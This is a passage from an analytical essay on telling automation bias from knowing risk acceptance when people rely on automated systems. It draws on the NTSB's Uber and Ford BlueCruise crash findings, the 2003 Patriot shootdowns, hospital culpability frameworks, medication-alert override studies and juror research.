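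Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, during which people became much more familiar with AI, and the cadets were also far better at the practice task. According to the paper, if standing procedures directed personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the fault would lie with decisions higher up, not with an operator's automation bias.

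### Would someone who accepted the risk behave differently?

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors. They wrote that training and new procedures are the favoured responses but do not address every cause. The behaviour that researchers measure is often compatible with a deliberate choice.

Nearly all the experiments count *agreement with wrong outputs*, which is the least informative sign, as the pharmacist's single approval illustrates. A long run of approvals reveals a little more. If she were weighing a known risk, she should check more often when the drug is dangerous, so checking opioids no more often than vitamins suggests that she was not weighing the risk case by case. She could still have knowingly decided to approve everything.

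*A change from an initial judgement* is better evidence that the system influenced the decision. It also shows that the reviewer knew she disagreed with the system, because she had just reached the opposite view. But she may have switched because she thought the system was more likely to be right, or because she doubted it and did not think the point was worth pursuing. Most cases of knowing acceptance would leave no such evidence, since a person who has decided not to check usually forms no initial judgement to change.

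*Time spent* on a review is ambiguous when it is short. A reviewer may approve in two seconds because she is confident, has decided not to check, or has 200 prescriptions waiting. A longer time can be more informative. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who accepted it spent no more than usual. Both groups had worked at the same pace until then. A reviewer who slows down at a contradictory reading and then approves has probably noticed something, which fits risk acceptance better than inattention. But she may have misunderstood the reading or been interrupted.

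Eye-tracking gives a finer measure, but the differences it detects are tiny. When the Nottingham readers examined cancers that the AI tool had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences can show up in averages over many readings, but nobody could recognise them in a single reading.

*Information sought* depends on how much work a check takes. In the life-support simulation, students opened nearly all the readings they needed when two were enough. For the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system to confirm a diagnosis, and students with the most automated aid skipped more of these steps. They could have been weighing the effort against the risk, or their attention could have drifted. In the second experiment, four of the five students who opened everything and then approved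 had not taken in what they saw, although their behavior looked more like a knowing decision. Researchers could identify the fifth only because they stopped the simulation and asked him.

### From a group to one person

People vary widely around the group average. Skitka's students followed about four of the six wrong instructions on average, but nearly a quarter followed all six and one student followed none. Laboratory rates also do not transfer directly to a workplace. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language-model support for physicians used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Wrong outputs are also much more common in many experiments than in workplaces. Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 in 40 cases, whereas the pharmacist could expect one in 2,000.

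Even if the laboratory matched the workplace perfectly, a comparison between groups could not explain an individual's error. In the first life-support experiment, one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the critical fault. At that rate, about three of the 42 students with an aid would have misdiagnosed it even without one, but 18 did. This suggests that the aid caused about 15 of the 18 errors, although the estimate is rough because there were so few students. The comparison does not show which students the aid misled, or whether any of them knew the risk.

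## How do accident boards work out what an operator knew?

An accident board has to explain what one person did on one occasion, and it cannot rerun the event. The person's own account matters, but it may be sincere and wrong. In Mosier's study, for example, pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Boards therefore gather records that do not depend on anyone's memory and check people's accounts against them.

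Investigators usually follow a set order. They secure the recorders before the data is overwritten and align every recorded event to one clock. They reconstruct what the system displayed and what the operator could have seen. They interview the operator and her colleagues, and examine her training and earlier behaviour. Then they ask why her action made sense to her at the time, given what she knew, where her attention was and what she was trying to do.

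Reconstructing what the operator's display showed can reveal that the obvious explanation is wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after reporting it as a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. Someone with only the crew's reports might have wrongly concluded that the crew followed an incorrect output rather than failed to take in a correct one.

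### Why boards keep blame out

An operator who expects a prosecutor to read her interview has good reason to say little. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, addresses this problem in its rules for investigating civil aircraft accidents, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and states must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. They must not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

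Similar principles apply outside aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates road, rail and sea accidents as well as air crashes. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

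An operator's candour is especially valuable for telling over-trust from risk acceptance, because often only she can say that she knew about the risk and went ahead. But that admission could do her serious harm in court. Legal protection in the United States covers civil suits but not criminal trials. The police also investigate many of the same accidents for their own purposes, so an operator cannot always know who will eventually hear what she tells the board.

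### The operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

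| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, holds back braking for one second, gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
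| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

This was an omission error because the system flagged nothing until it was too late, and the operator had not noticed the pedestrian on her own. The rest of the footage showed that her last look down was part of a pattern. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console, and she looked there 23 times in the final three minutes.

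The camera footage did not show what she was looking at, but it did show her placing a phone there before the drive. Tempe police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. Together, the direction of her gaze and the streaming records are strong evidence that the phone was distracting her, though neither shows this on its own.

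In her interview, the operator said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. That is a good reason to doubt her account of those moments, but it is not evidence of how far she trusted the car.

Investigators also had to establish whether anyone could have seen the pedestrian in time. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood at the site in dark clothing with a bicycle. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, much farther than the dashboard video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The test driver presumably knew that someone would be there, so the test probably overstated what an unprepared driver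 could have done. The NTSB also allowed for a bend in the road, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lane, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding.

The operator's training record ruled out simple ignorance. She had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies simulating jaywalkers. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could fire operators for it. The board concluded that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

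### Complacency or a chance she knew she was taking?

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It described an earlier 26.5-second look down on the same stretch of road as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Both descriptions can be true, because trusting the car can lead a person to choose to watch a programme. She could also make that choice knowing that the car might fail.

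The evidence firmly supports complacency if that means too little monitoring. It less strongly supports the finding that complacency *caused* the operator's distraction. For the causal claim, the board cited studies showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, but its account of her interview doesn't mention how often she expected the car to make a mistake. This is close to the circular labelling that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to.

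The board was more cautious about the pedestrian, saying it could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her. The same uncertainty applies to the operator, because the camera showed where the operator was looking but nobody recorded what they expected.

This gap may not matter much to a board that aims to prevent accidents. An alarm that sounds when the operator looks away would help both someone who trusts the car too much and someone who is taking a chance. Uber installed such an alarm after the crash. A criminal court, however, has to consider which of the two the operator was doing, and a later section describes how Arizona prosecuted the operator.

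### What Uber's managers knew

The evidence of what the company knew is better, because Uber had to explain its design and staffing decisions to investigators. Its engineers expected the driving system to raise false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

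Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

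The people who made these decisions knew about a limitation and chose to proceed, which is much closer to risk acceptance than anything the investigation established about the operator. Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, since it trained its operators to expect them, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, and it is harder to judge what Uber knew about the risk of doing so. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars, and argued that a new tablet made recording easier. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. It also found that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency".

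That finding describes a failure to understand a risk, but Uber was partly aware of it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It usually checked the footage only after someone reported a possible violation, so it had little idea how many other operators were breaking the rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

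The company therefore seems to have accepted the limits of its software partly because it overestimated the person who was supposed to make up for them. A finding of "over-trust" that covered only the operator would leave this out.

Changes made after an accident can show that a safer option existed, but the operating conditions may have changed too. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, which suggests that the radar interference was solvable. It also stopped holding back emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at up to 25 mph, compared with a limit of 45 mph at the time of the crash, so the result does not show that its original worry about false alarms was unfounded.

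### The Patriot crews of 2003

Time pressure can make the operator's beliefs less important, because she may have had no chance to act on a doubt. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified two coalition aircraft, and Patriot crews shot them down, killing three people. On 22 March, a Patriot identified a British Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both men on board. Citing the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident, Coco (2023) writes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the crew had about a minute to decide and lacked proper training.

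The British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, it attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures, and judged that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. It noted that the Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode because it was faster. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default.

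But in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. A log of that decision would look much like the pharmacist's.

To show that a crew had accepted the risk of misclassification, investigators would need evidence that the crew knew about it. The findings on training suggest otherwise, since people whose instructors spent little time on false alarms were unlikely to expect one. But those findings do not prove that no crew member had heard of earlier errors. Investigators would have to trace whether word of each known misclassification got from the people who discovered it to the people at the console. If the warnings reached headquarters but not the crew, any decision to accept the risk was made at headquarters.

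The description of the shootdowns as "automation bias" appears to come from later researchers, not from either inquiry. Coco attributes it to the researchers Mary Cummings and Paul Scharre, not to the British investigation. Kahn and colleagues also take it from a researcher, who wrote after the events that Patriot operators had shown "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

The label may still be partly right. Kahn and colleagues argue that doctrine, rote training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had taught operators to trust the system without question. But a crew who believed that a missile was heading for their radar also had to consider that they might die if they waited. They had a minute to decide and little preparation for false alarms, so they relied on the system at least partly because of these constraints. Calling their trust "unwarranted" also leaves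 open whether it was unwarranted given what they knew, or only given what their superiors knew.

### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB has also cited ordinary drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both crashes involved driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

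The NTSB's latest findings of this kind are in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, and neither they nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

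Unlike the Patriot consoles, these cars had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze. The system issued an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A module also stored the direction of the driver's gaze for the five seconds before a crash, and whether the system had classified the driver as attentive, which it had in both crashes.

In the San Antonio crash, the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, but the underlying data contradicted this. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. He was mostly looking at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. The system still classified him as attentive because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its timer. An investigator who had received only the classification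 would have concluded that he was not distracted.

The car had also alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. This does not prove that he noticed the alerts, and he later told Ford that he did not recall any. He also said that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The only photograph the system stored, taken two seconds before the crash, appeared to show his left eye closed and his right eye partly open. A blink, drowsiness and a downward glance can look the same in a single frame, and the board found no other evidence of fatigue.

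In Philadelphia, even the detailed gaze data were misleading. They placed the driver's eyes on the road for all five seconds, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the stored photograph showed her holding a dark object in front of her. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone, and that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight. Police could not download the phone's data to confirm that she was using it.

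The board named overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both crashes. The San Antonio evidence supports distraction well, but overreliance is an inference about why the driver let himself be distracted. The Philadelphia crash has more possible explanations. A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash measured alcohol in the driver's blood serum at 0.126 grams per decilitre, and she was driving about 27 mph over the limit. The board listed impairment first, and a drunk driver looking at a phone could have hit a stopped car without any automation.

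It is also unclear how much either driver could have known about the system's limits. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford was worried about false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford also told investigators that it did not expect its automatic emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The manual did tell drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, so a driver who looked away could knowingly accept a general risk of crashing, but he could not weigh a specific limitation that nobody had told him about. Ford, like Uber, knew about its system's limitation and relied on a person to compensate for it.

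The NTSB excluded inexperience as a factor in the San Antonio crash, noting that the driver had owned the car since new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed knowledgeable about BlueCruise. He could have learned from that driving how well the system usually worked, but he would not have learned how it failed unless he had approached a stationary vehicle at high speed.

### Evidence the investigators could not get

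The San Antonio driver spoke to police at the scene and to Ford two weeks later, but declined through his attorney to speak to the board. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending with no trial date. Drivers in that position have little reason to tell anyone how far they trusted the car.

Some of the electronic evidence was missing too. In San Antonio, the module meant to store the car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so nobody can say whether the car detected the stopped vehicle. Federal rules did not require the car to keep this data. The board also failed to obtain the records of the driver's second phone, despite several subpoenas.

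Investigators also depended on the manufacturer, Ford, which decrypted the gaze data with a tool that was not commercially available. The NTSB disclosed early in the San Antonio investigation that Ford was a formal party to it. A company whose decisions were under examination therefore controlled access to some of the best evidence about the driver, though this does not show that the data were wrong.

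To show that BlueCruise made a driver less watchful, investigators would want to compare how often he looked away with the system on and off. If he glanced at his screen just as often when he was steering the car himself, the cause might be a habit that had little to do with trust in the automation. But the module that stores detailed gaze data records only while BlueCruise is engaged, and only around a crash or sudden braking, so even a complete record would not have allowed this comparison.

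## How do medical reviews classify an error made with a decision aid?

Hospitals usually run two separate processes after an accident. In one, staff look for weaknesses in the system and do not assess individuals' conduct. In the other, managers or regulators examine conduct, but only if someone has raised a concern about it. Neither process usually determines whether a clinician over-trusted a decision aid or knowingly took a chance, because the first is not designed to do so and most cases never reach the second.

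### Reviews that leave blame out

American hospitals commonly use root cause analysis for the first process, working backwards from an accident to the conditions that produced it. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) describes a version that more than 20 health organisations endorsed. Within 72 hours, someone scores the event by how likely a repeat is and how severe it would be. If the score is high enough, a team of four to six people who were not involved interviews those who were, works out the causes and proposes changes. The hospital then measures whether the changes work. The team treats an individual's mistake as a symptom of a wider problem, and nobody may use its findings to punish staff.

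This suits over-trust fairly well, because a hospital can change the training and screen designs that encourage it, but it suits deliberate choices less well. The team must refer any event that may be "blameworthy" to whoever commissioned the review. Blameworthy events include crimes, patient abuse, substance abuse and acts that the organisation defines as "intentionally or deliberately unsafe". Suppose a radiologist signs off scans without reading them fully, knowing that the AI system sometimes misses things. She might meet that definition in one hospital but not in another. She also has a reason to tell the team that she overlooked something rather than that she knowingly took the risk.

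NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* separates the two processes even more strictly. Staff who carry out a safety review may not apportion blame or decide whether the harm was preventable. Those questions go to employers, professional regulators, coroners or the police. Hospitals can also record a new case and contact the people affected without investigating, if they and their local health board are satisfied that they are already managing a known risk. Deaths that probably resulted from problems in care always require an investigation. But if a known weakness in an AI tool causes another non-fatal injury, perhaps nobody will ask what the clinician involved knew.

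The National Patient Safety Foundation also wants hospitals to review close calls, which it says are 10 to 300 times as common as the accidents they precede. When a decision aid is involved, close calls include wrong outputs that a clinician caught in time. Records of these catches would be useful evidence, because a radiologist who correctly overruled the software three times last month was evidently still checking some of its work.

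### A missed bleed and the culpability tree

Many organisations judge conduct with a version of the "culpability tree", a flowchart that the British psychologist James Reason published in 1997. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, is one adaptation.

Imagine a radiologist working through a night's head scans. An AI system marks one scan clear, and she signs it off as normal after 40 seconds. It shows a small bleed. Another doctor relies on her report and gives the patient a blood thinner, which worsens the bleeding and causes brain damage. The hospital's protocol requires radiologists to read every scan in full, whatever the software shows. Reviewers using Reason's tree would go through these steps:

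1. They ask whether she intended the act and its consequences. She meant to sign the report but not to hurt anyone, which rules out sabotage.
2. They ask whether she had taken alcohol or drugs. She had not.
3. They ask whether she knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. If she did, and the procedure was available, workable and correct, this was a possibly reckless violation. If the procedure was unworkable, it was a "system-induced" violation.
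4. If she did not knowingly break a procedure, they apply the substitution test. If comparable colleagues would have done the same, the error was blameless, although a history of similar errors may call for training. If they would not have, the error was system-induced if she lacked training or experience, and possibly negligent if she did not.

The third step matters most here, and it concerns what she knew about the rule, not the risk. If she skimmed the scan because she was convinced that the software never misses a bleed, she over-trusted it, but the tree classes her as possibly reckless because she knew the protocol. A colleague at a hospital with no such protocol might know that the software misses some bleeds and rely on it anyway. He has accepted a risk, but if his peers do the same, the tree classes his error as blameless.

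An earlier NHS guide included the question of whether the person had knowingly departed from protocol, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) drops that question. Reviewers start with the substitution test, considering whether peers would have acted the same way. If so, they normally stop there. Otherwise, they consider training, supervision and whether the protocols were workable, and only then "recklessness, wilful neglect or an intention to cause harm". None of the questions covers what a decision aid displayed or what staff knew about its errors.

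Starting with the substitution test protects staff from blame for habits everyone shares. But the test can show only that a habit was normal. If a whole department skims the scans the software has cleared, the radiologists may all trust the software too much, consider the risk worth taking, or have too many scans to read.

### Asking colleagues to read the scan again

Reviewers often apply the substitution test by imagining what a peer would have done, but Aiyer and colleagues found that people's answers to such questions shift with the outcome. A blinded re-read avoids this problem. The hospital puts the scan in an ordinary worklist, among many normal scans, and gives it to radiologists who have never heard of the case. Half of them see the AI's original "clear" mark, and the other half see no AI output.

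| Without the AI output | With the "clear" mark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most find the bleed | Most miss it | The mark misleads competent readers and probably misled her |
| Most miss it | Most miss it | The bleed was hard to see, and the software made little difference |
| Most find it | Most find it | Something else was involved, such as fatigue, haste or a decision not to look |

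Suppose eight of ten colleagues find the bleed without the mark, and three of another ten find it with the mark. Two in ten would have missed it anyway, so the mark accounts for about five of the seven misses in the second group. That makes it about 70% likely that the mark caused the original radiologist's miss, if she resembles her colleagues and the mark never helps anyone find a bleed. The estimate is rough because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time even if the mark had no effect. Few hospitals can spare even these 20 radiologists for one scan.

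Asking just one colleague takes less effort but is much less informative. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI systems assessed 3,902 head scans. The AI systems flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these and missed the other eight. So even if a colleague finds the bleed, the original reader may have made a mistake that competent radiologists make fairly often.

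Bleeds that the software misses may be easier for people to see. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the AI services missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists caught all of them. A radiologist there who signed off one of those scans as clear would have been an exception, but not necessarily careless, because zero misses in 45 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

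The re-read has to take place under the same conditions as the night shift. If colleagues find the bleed at their usual pace but miss it when they have 40 seconds per scan, time pressure is a better explanation than trust in the AI. The hospital also needs the exact output the radiologist saw. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images.

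If the mark misleads most colleagues, the hospital can ask them what they believed about the software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers assumed that the developers had tuned the tool to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. If the radiologist's colleagues all say something similar, she probably believed it too. Their answers would be evidence of over-trust that does not depend on her own account, but reviewers would still have to find out whether the supplier had encouraged the belief.

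### Why at-risk behaviour is the hard middle

Many hospitals use a simpler scheme called "just culture", associated with the safety consultant David Marx, which divides conduct into three classes. *Human error* is inadvertent. *At-risk behaviour* is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who does not recognise the risk or mistakenly believes it is justified. *Reckless behaviour* is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Marx gives an example of human error, drifting over the speed limit without noticing, and describes at-risk behaviour as taking shortcuts. Under this scheme, managers should support people who make errors, coach those who misjudge the risks they take, and discipline those who are reckless.

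Reviewers can classify both automation bias and deliberate risk acceptance as at-risk behaviour. A *Just Culture Guide* (2017) from Los Angeles County includes a question about whether the employee had a "good faith, but mistaken belief that the risk was insignificant or justifiable". The answer would be "yes" both for a radiologist who over-trusted the software and thought the risk insignificant, and for one who accepted the risk because they thought it justifiable.

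| What happened | Reason's tree, if she knew of a full-read rule | Just culture |
|---|---|---|
| She read the whole scan but did not take in the bleed | Blameless, system-induced or possibly negligent error | Human error |
| She skimmed it, believing the software almost never misses a bleed | Possibly reckless violation | At-risk behaviour |
| She skimmed it, knowing the software misses some and thinking the risk justified | Possibly reckless violation | At-risk behaviour, or a justifiable choice if she was right |
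| She skimmed it, knowing the risk was serious and unjustified | Possibly reckless violation | Reckless behaviour |
| She skimmed it because the queue left no time | System-induced violation | Depends on whether she had a real choice |

The second and third rows call for different coaching, for the same reasons as in the pharmacist's case. Reviewers could tell them apart by recording which half of the Los Angeles question the radiologist answered "yes" to and what miss rate she had in mind.

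Official guidance also differs on where recklessness begins. AHRQ's *System-Focused Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* defines reckless behaviour as "conscious and deliberate violations of procedures and policies". By that definition, anyone who knowingly skips a required full read is reckless, even if she thinks the risk is small. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* criticises this approach because it leads organisations to discipline people for breaches that are widespread or committed in good faith. ECRI's position fits the meaning of recklessness better, because knowing that one is breaking a rule is different from knowing that one is endangering a patient, especially if everyone else breaks the rule too.

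Marx's categories have changed. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) lists the four in his 2001 primer as human error, negligent conduct, reckless conduct and knowing violations. That version at least separated negligence from knowing violations, although "knowing" still referred to knowledge of rules.

Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the criticism of "complacency" as a folk model, objects in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that sorting behaviour by assumptions about people's intentions and awareness "is only apparently simple". He is right that the three labels can make a guess look like a finding. But a hospital has to ask what its staff knew to find out whether they need better information or a different policy.

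### What clinicians record when they override a warning

One way to find out what clinicians were thinking is to ask them at the time, as hospitals have done for years with medication alerts. These alerts warn prescribers about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a duplicate drug, and anyone who overrides one often has to give a reason. An override is an explicit decision to proceed despite a warning, so it should be one of the easiest cases in which to document risk acceptance.

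In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts. The researchers then took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate.

The most common reason prescribers chose from the menu for an override was "will monitor as recommended". This looks like a clear case of risk acceptance, since the prescriber acknowledges the danger and promises to manage it. But the researchers checked 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found that the prescriber had done the monitoring in only 43. The other prescribers may have meant to monitor and forgotten, or may have chosen any reason that would clear the screen.

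Missing reasons were also misleading. In 80 cases the prescriber chose "other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. An investigator who relied only on the alert log would have underestimated how much thought went into those decisions and overestimated how much monitoring followed the other decisions.

Whether an override was sensible depends heavily on the type of alert. A 2018 audit by Nanji and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports that clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate, but the figure was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and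 2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of a patient's kidney function. AHRQ PSNet cautions that the audit covered one hospital with an older, home-grown system.

The written reasons were worst where alerts were most numerous. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years. Clinicians overrode 95% of them. For 38% of the overrides, they selected "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43% they selected "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. They typed a reason for fewer than one override in 200, and about two-thirds of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Pharmacists who assessed 307 of the overrides judged 79% appropriate, which suggests that clinicians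 were often right to dismiss an alert even though their records seldom explain why.

More recent figures are no better. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Clinicians overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%), which suggests that they were not weighing each risk separately. But each patient triggered 11 alerts on average, and a doctor who has correctly dismissed ten has reason to expect that the eleventh is also a false alarm.

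A more specific alert can draw more useful answers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a prompt about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The prompt fired 1,243 times and drew 98 typed comments. Some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, some left the decision to a colleague, and some complained that the alert disrupted their work. A reviewer could follow up each of these explanations.

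The pharmacist with 200 releases a shift is in a worse position than any of these prescribers, because she is agreeing with the software and nothing prompts her to give a reason. If the hospital required her to type a reason for every approval, the Saudi results suggest that most of her entries would resemble the reasons recorded there.

### How jurors judge disagreement with an AI system

If the case goes to court in the United States, people with no medical training may have to judge the radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits over missed findings. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if the description did not mention AI, half did if the AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters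 did if the AI system had found it.

When both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed, telling jurors the system's false omission rate (the share of its "clear" results that are wrong) reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is perfect until they learn otherwise. But a reviewer trying to establish what the radiologist knew might hold the same figure against her if she had read it before her shift, because it would be evidence that she knew about the risk.

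Jurors also respond to when a radiologist consults the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a bleed. When she read the scan only once, with the AI result, 75% decided that she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it first without the AI result and then again with it, 53% did. Her conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions. Reading twice does produce better evidence, since it can show whether the AI output changed her mind. But the AI had found the bleed in both versions, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who signed off a scan marked "clear".

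Doctors who judge other doctors may also favour those who follow the software. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision, which is close to a substitution test. When the AI system recommended the standard dose, German physicians gave an average of 6.0 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 5.3 to one who rejected it, while Americans gave 5.5 and 4.7. When the system recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice made little difference to the ratings in any group.

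These verdicts give clinicians a reason other than trust to agree with an AI system. Some readers in the aneurysm study said legal concerns made it hard not to follow up what the tool had flagged. A doctor who doubts an output may therefore follow it because disagreeing would be harder to defend.

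## How do militaries assess civilian harm, and do they ask about state of mind?

When American forces may have killed civilians, military staff have to establish who died and how. US procedure does not require them to ask how far the people who approved the strike relied on a decision-support system (software that proposes options for a person to approve), or what error rate those people had been told. Investigators can still ask, but they usually do so only if they or a commander think of it.

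### From the first report to an investigation

During the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, commands began with a "credibility assessment", in which staff judged whether a US strike had more likely than not killed or injured civilians. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023) keeps the "more likely than not" standard, but tells officials to stop calling reports "credible" or "non-credible" and sets out three procedures.

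| Procedure | What staff must establish | Required question about reliance or error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Whether any US operation could have caused the reported harm | None |
| Civilian harm assessment | Whether US forces more likely than not harmed civilians and, where practicable, how many and how | None |
| Command investigation | The questions set by the officer who orders it | Only if that officer includes one |

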